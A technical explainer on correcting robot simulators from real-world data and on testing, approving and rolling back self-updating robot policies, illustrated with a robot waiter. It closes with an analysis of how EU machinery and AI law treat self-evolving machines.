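In one experiment, a robot arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. Each round used three real attempts and thousands of simulated ones. The arm missed the hole at first, but after two rounds it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. Another arm opened a drawer in all 20 attempts after one round. Starting with a very wide range of simulated conditions would have been a poor substitute for this real-world feedback. When the researchers greatly increased the random variation in a simulated cabinet's position, the arm still reached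 the handle but no longer learned to open the drawer.

SimOpt describes the settings with a single bell curve, which is a poor fit when there are two distinct explanations. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, allow for several peaks. Their method estimates the probability of each possible group of settings from Bayes' rule:

p(θ | real data) ∝ p(real data | θ) × p(θ).

Here p(θ) is how plausible the settings were beforehand, and p(real data | θ) is how likely those settings are to produce the recordings. Most simulators can't calculate this likelihood directly, so BayesSim runs the simulator with many random settings and trains a program to infer the settings from the results. When a cart balanced a pole of unknown length and mass, a long, light pole and a short, heavy one could explain the same movements, and BayesSim's estimate included both.

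Engineers could weigh weak brakes against a delay in the same way. If they start by considering the two equally likely and then measure a stop of 12 centimetres from 0.5 metres per second, with a standard error of 1 centimetre, the probability of a delay rises to 87%. They should then train the policy mostly with a delay and sometimes with weak brakes. They should still base the fixed limits for driving at 1.5 metres per second on weak brakes, the worse case, until another test rules them out.

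A narrower range helps most when the robot can't correct its mistakes. A simulated arm that had practised with a wide range of friction did well at pushing an object across a table, because it could adjust each push, but did badly at sliding a puck to a distant target with a single push. Practising with BayesSim's narrower range improved its results with the puck. A robot waiter braking for a child also gets only one chance, but a narrow range could be dangerous if it excludes the true value. These experiments can't show how often a range would exclude it, because the "real" data came from the same simulators and the true value was always among the options.

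### Learning the remaining error

Some errors don't correspond to any setting in the simulator. Engineers can train a program to correct them, by changing either the simulator's predictions or the commands it receives. Grounded action transformation, which Hanna and Stone introduced in 2017, changes the commands. *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) gives its formula as

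a_sim = f_sim⁻¹(s, f_real(s, a)).

The first learned model, f_real, predicts what the real robot would do if its policy gave command a in state s. The second, f_sim⁻¹, finds the command that makes the simulated robot do the same. Suppose the policy commands the waiter to slow at 1.67 metres per second squared, but the real robot slows at only 1.25. The program passes 1.25 to the simulator, and the simulated robot takes 0.40 metres to stop. Engineers then hold this correction fixed while the policy learns to brake earlier.

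The original method was unreliable with complex policies such as neural networks, according to Karnan, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*. They trained the correction by reinforcement learning instead. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, did something similar for a humanoid robot performing kicks and jumps:

sₜ₊₁ = f_sim(sₜ, aₜ + Δaₜ).

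Here Δaₜ is the learned correction to the command at time t. To train it, a program replays the real robot's commands in the simulator, rewards corrections that make the simulated movements match the recorded ones, and penalises large corrections. Engineers remove the correction after the policy has trained with it, because the real robot already has the weaknesses that the correction imitates.

Gao and colleagues first compared methods using a second simulator in place of the real world. After one second of replayed commands, the simulated robot's body was on average 81 millimetres from where it should have been. Fitting physical parameters reduced this error only to 78 millimetres, while correcting the simulator's predictions reduced it to 68 and correcting the commands reduced it to 38. On the physical robot, retraining cut the average position error from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick,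 and from 159 to 112 for a movement that was not in the recordings.

The movements in those recordings overheated the motors, and two robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded movements, so the researchers collected 100 and corrected only the four ankle joints.

Two methods from 2026 worked with only a few minutes of data. Dao and Fern tied a real spring to the leg of a four-legged robot, recorded it for less than five minutes, and trained a program to correct the simulated motor's turning force, or torque:

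torque = usual torque + Δτ(recent joint positions and speeds).

Before the correction, the robot could end a four-second walk more than 2 metres from where it should have been, and it failed completely when told to walk quickly to one side. After retraining, it could walk in every direction, with errors of at most about half a metre. The researchers also corrected the simulator for a robot that had no spring and walked on its hind legs. This reduced most of its errors, but in one turning test the error grew from 3 centimetres to about 29.

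In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator correction on 6.5 minutes of a humanoid walking, then used it to train other skills. The new policies used 20% less torque when running and were 43% more accurate at pulling with a requested force than policies from the uncorrected simulator. When trained to jump higher, the robot landed stably with the correction and failed on landing without it. The researchers could also pull its hand about without its body resisting, which is useful in a robot that people may bump into.

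*TAM* (2026) notes that learned corrections usually depend on a particular policy or task, so a new policy may require new recordings. Fey and colleagues avoided much of this problem by correcting each type of motor rather than a whole movement. Another limitation is harder to avoid. *World Translation* (2026) points out that learned corrections generally assume that the robot's recent history reveals whatever the simulator is missing. For example, a robot waiter's wheel readings don't show a wet patch ahead until the wheels reach it.

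Engineers can also limit the size of a correction. *QuadVerse* (2026), which trains four-legged robots, caps its correction at a fixed size, δ, so that it can't grow too large in situations outside the recordings. If δ for a robot waiter's braking were 0.5 metres per second squared, the program could reduce a command of 1.67 to 1.25, but never below 1.17. The cap would also make the simulator understate a brake failure worse than the designers expected.

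### Repairing the policy instead

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TRANSIC*, leave the simulator as it is and correct the policy. An operator watches a robot arm run a policy from simulation and takes over when it makes a mistake. A program learns to predict the change the operator makes:

correction = position after the takeover − position before it.

The arm also learns when operators tend to step in. When it later works alone, it follows its original policy and adds a correction only when it predicts that an operator would have intervened.

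The researchers used between 58 and 489 corrections for each of four furniture-assembly tasks. They also made the real conditions differ more from the simulator, for example by adding camera errors and weakening the arm's control. TRANSIC succeeded in 77% of attempts on average, compared with 18% for the best alternative. The alternative retrained the whole policy with extra weight on the takeovers. Jiang and colleagues found that such methods tended to erase what the policy had learned in simulation.

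A supervisor who sees a robot waiter overshooting can repair its policy by making it stop earlier, without knowing whether the brakes are weak or late. But the error remains in the simulator, so the next policy trained there will also learn to brake too late, and a test in the same simulator won't reveal the problem. The repair also depends on corrections made at speeds the robot has already driven, so it is a poor guide to braking at 1.5 metres per second. It would work best as a stopgap while engineers correct the simulator.

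*SPARR* (2026) also repairs the policy, using the robot's own attempts at assembly. During training, it adds a successful attempt to its store of good examples if the attempt took fewer steps than the median example. Favoring speed is sensible for fitting parts together, but a robot waiter that learned this way would copy its most hurried deliveries.

### Correcting the human model

Engineers can use the same loop to correct the simulated people, but they need recordings of people interacting with a competent robot to build a good human model, and they need a good human model to train that robot. *i-Sim2Real* (Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues, 2022) solved this circular problem for a robot arm that played table tennis cooperatively, trying to keep each rally going.

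The researchers first recorded a player hitting balls without a robot. They used the recordings to build a crude model of the player: 16 numbers giving the ranges of the ball's starting position, velocity and landing place. The robot practised against this model in simulation, then kept learning while playing with the real player. The researchers updated the model with recordings of this play and returned the robot to the simulator. The model changed much less at the second update than at the first, so they stopped after three rounds of training.

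The finished policies averaged 22 hits in a row, with a best of 150. For four of the five players, rallies were 70% to 175% longer than with a policy that had the same amount of real practice but no updates to its player model. The average improvement across all players was only about 9%, because the most skilled players' long rallies counted for more. This is good evidence that correcting a human model can help, but each player had a separate model and policy, and all the players were trying to help the robot.

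A restaurant's simulator would need a model of comfort as well as movement. Its engineers could record how often customers lean back when the robot stops at each distance and change the simulated customers to match. Complaints are harder to use, because

share who complain = share who are uncomfortable × share of those who say so.

If 10 in 100 customers complain when a robot is 80 centimetres away, and only one uncomfortable customer in three says anything, then 30 were uncomfortable. A simulator that produced ten complaints would match the recordings even if only ten of its simulated customers were uncomfortable. Engineers could estimate how many uncomfortable customers stay silent by asking a random sample afterwards whether the distance bothered them.

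An intervention also prevents engineers from seeing what would have happened without it. When a supervisor stops the robot because a child is running towards it, the recording shows how the child moved up to that point, but not whether the child would have dodged. Engineers can use the recorded movement to correct how simulated children run, but they shouldn't treat the encounter as evidence that the robot would or wouldn't have hit the child.

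There is little evidence for correcting simulated people's reactions in this way. Abeyruwan and colleagues corrected a simulation of where players hit the ball, but did not try to model whether the players felt comfortable. *SymBridge* (2025) comes closer by having people interact with a virtual robot that appears in the room through augmented reality. Their feedback is used to select examples for retraining the program that chooses the robot's responses. With no risk of a collision, a customer could use such a system to judge a robot that stops 50 centimetres away. But this corrects the robot's behaviour rather than a simulated customer, and people may be calmer when they know the robot can't touch them.

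A model of people's movements can correctly predict how one joint responds to a robot but get another wrong. *Beyond Heuristics* (2026) compared measured and simulated joint angles during walking with and without an assistive robot. With the robot, the measured knee angle fell from 57.5 to 52.1 degrees, and the simulated one fell by a similar amount, from 58.4 to 53.0. But the measured ankle angle rose from 16.9 to 19.6 degrees, while the simulated one fell from 12.1 to 11.3. Engineers who checked only the knee would have missed this error.

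Making a human model match real behaviour more closely may not improve the robot's policy. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang and colleagues show that a robot can do better after training with people unlike those in the test, even when the researchers know exactly how the people in the test behave. Engineers should therefore judge a corrected human model partly by how well the policy trained with it works with real people.

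Until its model of human behavior is corrected, the robot can at least detect when the model fails. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a monitor that checks whether the model fits what people are doing, so that the robot can rely on the model less when it doesn't. For example, if a customer starts walking backwards to take a photograph, a robot waiter could slow down and save the recording for the next correction.

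### People and places missing from the recordings

Robots collect no data on situations they never reach. Dao and Fern encountered an extreme case with a humanoid that fell whenever it tried to walk backwards. Their recordings contained no successful backward walking, and the program found no settings that reproduced the falls. Every retrained policy failed the same way. Dao and Fern explain that adding the falls to the data wouldn't have solved the problem, because a program could match them by making the simulated robot fall for any reason.

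A careful robot waiter collects little data about the situations it avoids. If it avoids the aisle beside the play area at dinner time, its recordings will contain few children. A program that matched the simulator to these recordings would remove most of the simulated children, and the policy would get less practice at avoiding them. Engineers could instead use the recordings to correct how the simulated children move, and decide separately how often they appear.

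Weighting can help when the robot rarely visits a place. If it takes the crowded aisle on one trip in ten and the quiet aisle on the rest, engineers can give each recording from the crowded aisle nine times the weight, so that both aisles count equally. If the robot never takes the crowded aisle, weighting can't make up for the missing data, and someone has to test the robot there on purpose, perhaps after closing time with staff playing the customers.

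Frequent customers can distort the simulator, just as they distort a shared stopping distance. If the simulator draws its customers from recorded visits, the 20 office workers who come five times a week will appear more often than the 80 people who come once, and every policy trained in it will reflect that imbalance. Engineers can give each customer equal weight by dividing the weight of each visit by that person's number of visits, but customers who have stopped coming will still be missing.

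Old recordings can mislead too. After a mechanic replaces a robot's worn brakes, data from the month before no longer shows how the robot brakes. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a robot in a changing environment needs to forget some things to adapt. For a robot waiter, engineers could discard the old braking data and keep the recordings of how children ran, since the new brakes don't affect how children move.

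### Confident errors about contact

Contact is especially hard to correct because small errors in position cause large errors in force. Many simulators let a robot's foot sink slightly into the floor and calculate the force from the depth. In the simulator Fey and colleagues used, raising the robot by 2 millimetres cut the upward force by about half. If a replay of a recorded movement starts with the robot 2 millimetres too high, a program that learns to correct the simulated motors may make them compensate for the missing force. The simulated movement will then match the recording even though the motor correction is wrong.

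Fey and colleagues prevented this by estimating the correct foot position from the robot's joint and motion sensors before each replay. In a test between two simulators, this raised the share of runs in which the robot stayed up for 20 seconds from 49.8% to 96.7%. *QuadVerse* similarly calibrates contact with the ground first, so that the motor correction doesn't compensate for errors from the terrain. Other corrections may not fix contact errors. *VLaRL* (2026) reduced the difference between how a robot's vision system represented simulated and real scenes, but performance in simulation and reality still didn't always follow the same trend, probably in part because of differences in contact.

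After thousands of ordinary deliveries, a robot waiter's simulator could predict stopping distances to the nearest centimetre and still be badly wrong about how hard the robot would hit a child's shin. The simulator will calculate a precise force, but those deliveries include no such collisions that could correct it. Engineers need to measure the force separately, for example by driving the robot into a padded test leg fitted with a force sensor. Until then, they should assume the highest force they consider plausible when setting the robot's speed limits.

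## Testing, approving and withdrawing updates

After engineers retrain a policy in a corrected simulator, someone has to decide whether robots should use it around customers. Gao and colleagues distinguish between releasing a policy, which makes it available after it has passed validation, and activating it, which makes a particular robot run it. A restaurant chain could release a new policy on Tuesday, activate it on one robot on Wednesday and leave its other robots unchanged.

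Suppose the chain has 20 robot waiters, and each approaches customers 300 times a day. Last night's training produced a candidate policy that makes the robots stop closer to some regulars and cut the corner by the bar, saving four seconds per delivery.

### Checks before release

Nguyen and colleagues arrange the checks on an update in five layers. The layer that takes the least work comes first, so an update that changes too much fails before anyone spends time simulating it.

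This first layer is a trust region, a limit on how much one update may change the robot. Engineers could replay 10,000 recorded situations through the old and new policies and reject the update if any stopping distance changes by more than 5 centimetres. A harmful change should then be small enough to notice and undo. The limit should tighten when the simulator's predictions are uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a humanoid with a new gripper, which should accept only small changes to its grasp until it has more experience with the gripper.

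Small changes add up, though. At 5 centimetres a night, a robot waiter could move from 90 centimetres to 60 in six nights without breaking the limit. Engineers should therefore also limit how far the policy may move from the last version that passed a full test.

The next layer, a verification gate, runs the candidate update in a simulator or world model. Overnight, the robot can make thousands of simulated deliveries with worn brakes, wet floors and running children. These runs might reveal that the shorter route by the bar passes a blind corner. Before relying on the results, engineers should check that the simulator still matches the robot's brakes and wheels.

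The third layer, monotonicity, requires that no ability on a protected list of safety-critical abilities ever gets worse. For a robot waiter, the list would include braking for a child and stopping on command. Engineers should compare each candidate update with the best earlier version. If they compared it only with the previous day's version and tolerated a loss of half a percentage point, braking could get 15 percentage points worse in a month even though every update passed its test.

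The fourth layer checks the candidate against what operators and users want, because one that brakes perfectly may still be unwelcome. The manager may like saving four seconds, while customers at the bar may dislike a robot brushing past their stools. Engineers can show people both versions and ask which they prefer. Each answer provides at most one bit of information, so it makes sense to ask about the situations where people's preferences are least certain. If the robot wrote its own reward, somebody should also read it, which is much easier if the reward is ordinary code than if it is part of a neural network.

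The last layer, the human envelope, applies throughout the process. People can pause learning, restore an earlier version and lock parts of the robot, such as its emergency stop. This is the only one of the five layers that can still help after a robot has adopted an update.

### Starting with one robot

The chain should activate the new policy on one robot first. Suppose the policy has a fault that makes a robot touch a customer in 1% of approaches. One robot would touch about three people on the first day, compared with about 60 if all 20 ran the policy. The single robot would still have a 95% chance of revealing the fault that day. If the fault affects only 0.1% of approaches, that chance falls to 26%, and the robot needs about ten days to reach 95%.

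Managers should decide in advance what will end the trial, because it is tempting to explain away the first incident. They could end it immediately if the robot touches a customer or if the safety filter is triggered more often. Observers also need to ask customers how they felt, because a robot can annoy people without touching them.

If the trial goes badly, the chain rolls the robot back to an earlier policy known to be acceptable. Nguyen and colleagues find that recent systems increasingly store what a robot learns in small add-on modules, which engineers can remove without changing the main model. But even after a rollback, the robot may still remember stopping distances it learned under the faulty policy, and its recordings from that period may enter the next round of training. Engineers should set both aside until they have checked them.

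The old policy may also no longer suit the robot or its surroundings. If a mechanic changed the brakes during the trial, the robot's earlier braking distances are wrong. Staff who have learned to stay clear of the new route may now be standing on the old one. The chain should therefore store each policy with the settings it was tested with, retest the old version when the robot's body has changed, and tell the staff before switching back. Being able to roll back doesn't justify less testing beforehand, because restoring the old policy can't undo an injury such as a burn.

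### How much of this exists

The five layers are a proposal that Nguyen and colleagues assembled from separate lines of work, and they vary in maturity.

| Layer | Closest existing work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trust region | Limits on how far a humanoid's training may depart from a reference policy | Evidence over a long series of updates |
| Verification gate | Tests in simulators and world models | The model grows less accurate as the robot changes |
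| Monotonicity | None known in a humanoid | The whole layer |
| Alignment check | Methods that learn people's preferences from their choices | Checks on goals that a robot has set for itself |
| Human envelope | Software that checks another program's actions against written rules | A version that checks changes to a robot |

The evidence for the first layer comes from demonstrations of single skills. One humanoid learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles under limits built into its training, and it operated without a separate safety filter. Another combined a fixed footstep planner with learned corrections and crossed a beam 20 centimetres wide 20 times without failure, a result still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

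ShieldAgent, the rule-checking software in the last row, monitors software agents and caught 90.1% of violations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest turning robot safety standards into similar rules for checking proposed updates, but those standards are written for machines whose behaviour stays the same.

SafeFall is a last line of defence for when every check has failed. It predicts when a humanoid is about to fall and moves it into a protective posture. It worked in tests where a rope pulled a full-size robot over. The posture spreads the impact and shields fragile parts of the robot, but it would do little to protect a child standing underneath.

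No known humanoid enforces monotonicity, so none runs all five layers. This gap is the most worrying because learning is most likely to erase the abilities a robot seldom uses. It is also one of the easier gaps to narrow, since a maker that already stages tests with running children could run the same tests on every candidate update and reject any that does worse.

### Retesting the robot as a whole

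A new policy can make an unchanged safeguard fail more often. For example, under the old policy, a robot waiter's safety filter might step in on one delivery in 100 and fail once in every 1,000 times it steps in, so it fails on one delivery in 100,000. If the new policy has learned to drive fast and rely on the filter to slow it down, the filter might step in on 30 deliveries in 100. Even if it is just as reliable each time, it would then fail on 30 deliveries in 100,000.

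The fallback controller may have a similar problem. If engineers tested it only at 0.8 metres per second, they know that it can stop the robot within 20 centimetres at that speed. If the robot travels at 1.2 metres per second under the new policy, it needs 45 centimetres to stop with the same brakes. A monitor trained on the old policy's behaviour may also sound alarms all day because the robot now drives faster, and staff will start to ignore the alarms.

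Engineers may also overestimate how much protection several components provide together. Suppose the policy and the filter each miss one child in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same child once in 10,000 cases, but if a shared camera causes all their errors, both miss the same child once in 100. Testing the policy and the filter separately would not show whether their errors are independent.

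Nguyen and colleagues warn that changing one component alters the conditions in which the others work, so updates that are acceptable individually can still cause problems together. The chain should therefore test the exact combination of policy, monitor, filter and fallback that it plans to use. In simulation, engineers can switch the filter off to see how heavily the policy relies on it. They can cover a camera or weaken the brakes to check whether the fallback still works when something else has failed.

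### How many trials are enough

If a robot fails in a proportion p of its approaches, and each approach is independent of the others, the chance of n approaches without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the chain can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 such trials. A single failure considerably raises the number of trials needed.

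| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Days for one robot with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 100 |

These figures overstate the evidence if the trials resemble each other. Suppose 30 volunteers each receive ten approaches, and the results for any one volunteer have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 trials are then worth roughly

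300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 5%. It is better to test 300 people once each than 30 people ten times.

Staged tests can measure rare dangers in far fewer trials than ordinary use. If a child runs in front of a robot waiter once in 1,000 deliveries, 300 successful staged encounters show that the robot fails to brake in less than 1% of such encounters, or less than one delivery in 100,000. Showing the same in ordinary use would take about 300,000 deliveries. But the staged encounters have to resemble real ones, and a foam dummy on a rail may be easier to detect than a toddler under a tablecloth.

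Checking whether a protected ability has got worse also takes many trials. Suppose the old policy brakes correctly for a child in 99% of staged encounters and the new one in 97%, so failures are three times as common. Engineers would need about 600 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and 100 tests of each would usually miss it.

### What this means for nightly updates

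A robot waiter with a new policy every night makes only 300 approaches under each one. If none of them fails, the chain knows only that the policy's failure rate was probably below 1%, and by then the robot has replaced it. If all 20 robots shared a policy, they would make 6,000 approaches a day, and a day without failures would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 0.05% or more. But the chain would get that result only after the robots had used the policy on 6,000 customers.

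Overnight testing is possible in principle. If each staged approach takes a minute, 3,000 approaches take 50 hours, which five robots could complete in a ten-hour night. But people would have to play the customers for all 50 hours, every night. Simulated customers would cost less, but a test with no failures would put an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulator.

Frequent updates also give bad policies more chances to pass testing. Suppose one update in 20 would make the robot fail in 1% of approaches. Nightly training would produce about 18 of these a year, and each would have a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, so on average nearly one a year would reach customers. The same test would reject about a quarter of the policies that fail in only 0.1% of approaches.

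If engineers retest a rejected policy in case its failure was bad luck, they should count the failures from every attempt, including attempts with slightly altered versions of the same policy. If they instead ran the 300 trials up to 20 times and accepted the first set with no failures, a policy with a 1% failure rate would have a 63% chance of passing.

Engineers can test an update with fewer trials if they limit where it can change the robot's behavior. Suppose they are 95% confident that the old policy fails in less than 0.1% of approaches, and the new policy behaves identically in 99% of approaches. They can then concentrate their trials on the remaining 1%. If 300 trials there produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate in those approaches is below 1%, which adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the total. Both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence.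 The system must be designed to confine the change, because retraining a whole neural network usually alters its output slightly everywhere.

The chain could go further and test every permitted behaviour before learning begins. If a robot waiter may stop at any of five distances from a customer, the chain's 20 robots could complete 3,000 trials at each distance in two and a half days of ordinary approaches. Nightly updates could then choose among the five distances without introducing a new movement. The trials would have to include crowded aisles, because the robot might learn to use the shortest distance where it is riskiest. This testing makes nightly learning reasonably safe physically, but a tested distance can still be wrong for a particular customer, and the chain would have to ask people to find that out.

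### Measuring a series of updates

A single test shows how a robot behaves under one policy. Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures, taken over many updates, to judge the process that produces the policies.

The adaptation rate shows how quickly a robot recovers when conditions change. Let u₀ be its average performance before the change. Then

adaptation rate = 1/Δ,

where Δ is the number of updates until performance is back to at least (1 − ε)u₀, and ε is a small tolerance. The transient cost is the performance lost on the way:

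transient cost = sum of (u₀ − performance after each update), from the change until recovery.

Suppose a robot waiter makes 100 good deliveries a night until the restaurant lays a thick carpet. It makes 70 the first night after that, then 80, 90 and 96 after three successive updates. If recovery means getting within 5% of its original performance, the robot recovers after three updates, so its adaptation rate is 1/3. Its transient cost is the sum of its shortfalls, 30 + 20 + 10 + 4 = 64 deliveries. A robot that made 20, 20, 20 and then 96 deliveries would have the same adaptation rate but a transient cost of 244.

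The forgetting rate compares each skill with the best the robot has ever done:

forgetting rate = average over all skills of (best score so far − score now).

If braking has fallen from 100% to 98%, clearing plates from 90% to 80%, and approaching tables has stayed the same, the forgetting rate is the average drop, 4 percentage points. This average can hide the loss of a critical skill. If a robot with 20 skills completely forgets how to brake and keeps the other 19, its forgetting rate is only 5 points, so makers should report each protected skill separately.

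The safety-regression rate is the share of updates that leave the robot outside its permitted limits:

safety-regression rate = updates that break a protected limit / all updates.

If two of 30 approved nightly updates turn out to have safety faults, the rate of faulty updates is 0.067. This rate counts a slightly late stop and a scalded child equally, so it needs to be accompanied by a record of severity. Measuring it also requires different tests from those used to approve the updates, because a test that missed a fault once will probably miss it again.

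A robot can score well on all four measures by avoiding whatever it does badly. If the waiter stops visiting the tables on the carpet, its performance may recover at once. Nguyen and colleagues similarly note that fixed benchmarks can overrate a robot that chooses its own tasks. They add that a slow recovery may mean either a weak learning program or an unusually hard change. Testing two learning programs on the same new carpet would help to show which. No benchmark yet makes this comparison for humanoids while both the surroundings and the robot's body change, which Nguyen and colleagues consider the most important gap in their survey.

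### What European law will require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. According to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, member states do not have to pass their own laws for the regulation to take effect. The Machinery Regulation covers machines in general, so a robot waiter sold to restaurants would normally fall under it. It excludes many household appliances, as well as research machines built for temporary use in laboratories.

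Annex III of the regulation sets out the safety duties. Several deal directly with machines that change after sale.

| Duty in Annex III | What it could mean for a robot waiter |
|---|---|
| Assess foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution before selling it | The maker considers every route and stopping distance that learning could produce |
| Keep the machine within its defined task and movement space | The robot can't learn to leave the dining room or pick up a child |
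| Prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including during learning | The robot may learn a new stopping distance, but not to brake later for a child |
| Make it possible to correct the machine at all times | Staff can correct unsafe behaviour without waiting for the next update |
| Record the decisions of safety software and keep the data for one year | The maker can reconstruct why the robot did or did not brake |
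| Log interventions and versions of safety software for five years after each upload | The maker can show which braking software the robot had |

The regulation allows robots to learn on the job, and prohibits changes to settings and rules only "where such modifications could lead to hazardous situations". The maker therefore has to know which changes are harmless before the robot makes them, which is much easier if learning can affect only a short list of tested behaviours.

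The two records serve only to prove compliance to national authorities, so these provisions give an injured customer no right to see them. The records are also kept for different periods, so if an investigation starts 18 months after an accident, the maker may be able to identify the braking software but have no data on its decisions. A separate duty requires the machine to collect evidence of any modification to its installed software, which would include a nightly policy update.

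Another provision requires makers to reduce the operator's stress and fatigue, partly by "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A maker would therefore struggle to justify a robot waiter that is safe only if an employee watches it closely all evening.

The same provision comes closest to requiring polite behaviour. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond to people "adequately and appropriately", through words, gestures, facial expressions or movement, and must explain its planned actions to operators. But the provision's stated aim is to reduce discomfort and stress for the operator, which the regulation defines as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A restaurant customer does none of these things, so it is uncertain whether one who felt crowded by a robot waiter could rely on the provision.

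The original risk assessment covers updates that the maker planned. An unplanned change can count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also requires certain new protective measures. For example, a robot waiter might unexpectedly learn to reverse out of aisles and need a rear guard sensor, which means altering its safety controls. According to the recitals (the explanatory introduction) in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the adopted text of the same law, the person who carries out such a modification must have the machine's compliance assessed again. This rule is easier to apply when a mechanic fits a new arm than when a training program makes the change overnight. Nguyen and colleagues also consider it unsettled whether the maker or the operator is responsible for harm from behaviour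 a robot developed by itself.

### When an outside body must assess the robot

Makers can assess most machines themselves. Annex I of the regulation lists exceptions, including machine-learning systems that perform a safety function and whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving". A safety function, such as automatic braking for a child, is meant to protect people from a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. The maker of such a machine-learning system must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, as the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm. If a robot's braking relies on such a system, the notified body assesses the braking system, not the whole robot.

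The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and readers disagree about whether it includes models that stop learning before they go on sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that a neural network that detects people has self-evolving behaviour because it acquired that behaviour through training, even if its weights never change again. Intertek sells assurance services for AI systems, so it would benefit from a broad definition, but the regulation's recitals give its argument some support. They explain the stricter treatment by pointing to features such as opacity and dependence on data, which a network with fixed weights also has.

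The narrower reading relies on another recital, which exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", since a frozen network can no longer learn. But the recital also describes the exempt software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which fits hand-written code better than a trained network. Annex III supports the narrower reading more clearly, because it refers to hazards that arise as a machine evolves during its life. On balance, the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours a system that still changes. A cautious maker would still budget for an outside assessment of any trained network that performs a safety function.

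The two readings would lead to different requirements for many robots. A frozen network that measures the distance to people for a fixed safety filter would need assessment by a notified body under the broad reading, but possibly not under the narrow one. A robot that automatically retrains its braking network on its own recordings every night would probably need it under both, even if the network is frozen during the day, because the system as a whole keeps evolving.

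The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap avoids this ambiguity by treating "learned" and "learning" AI separately, but it is a plan for aviation and sets no rules for robots in restaurants.

The European Commission's guide to the regulation is late. The Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the editors of the Commission's guide had not yet fully agreed the draft on AI safety functions. The finished guide will not be binding. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), officials explained that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A representative of the European standards bodies said at the same meeting that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, perhaps because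 few machines seemed to use it for safety.

Four manufacturers' associations have asked for the entries on self-evolving systems to be postponed, according to IBF Solutions. The EU left those entries in place when it amended the regulation in July 2026.

Even with a clear definition, a notified body could not be sure its assessment would still hold after the next update. Nguyen and colleagues argue that approval needs to cover the process that produces new behaviour, and that existing robot standards offer no clear way to recertify a machine as it changes. They also find no agreed method for auditing a change afterwards. A maker could at least record what each update changed, which tests it passed and how the robot then behaved.

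### The link with the AI Act

The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Makers of products under Section A must meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B, most of those requirements take effect only once the product law includes them. The move was meant to spare machinery makers from following two overlapping sets of rules.

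The Commission must now add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It will do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the EU's lawmakers have empowered it to write. The new requirements are due to apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to AI in regulated products. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, a learning robot waiter will be subject to the Machinery Regulation's existing duties.

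The new requirements will cover only high-risk systems. An AI system inside a machine is generally high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs a third-party assessment. The amendment narrowed the meaning of a safety function, so that a system has one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only convenience, user assistance or efficient service do not qualify, even inside a regulated machine.

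A policy that only learns how far from each customer to stop, within limits enforced by fixed code, would therefore probably need no outside assessment. The rest of Annex III would still apply to the robot, including the duties to keep it within its defined task and prevent hazardous changes. A policy that steers the whole robot is a less certain case, because under the AI Act a component whose failure endangers people can also count as a safety component, whatever its purpose. If the robot has a learned brake that already requires assessment by a notified body, the steering policy might count as high-risk too.

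A maker can avoid most of this uncertainty by keeping the brake and the safety filter in ordinary code and letting the robot learn only its manners. The policy could then change every night without any outside body examining how the robot treats customers, leaving the maker and the restaurant to check whether customers find it rude or frightening.
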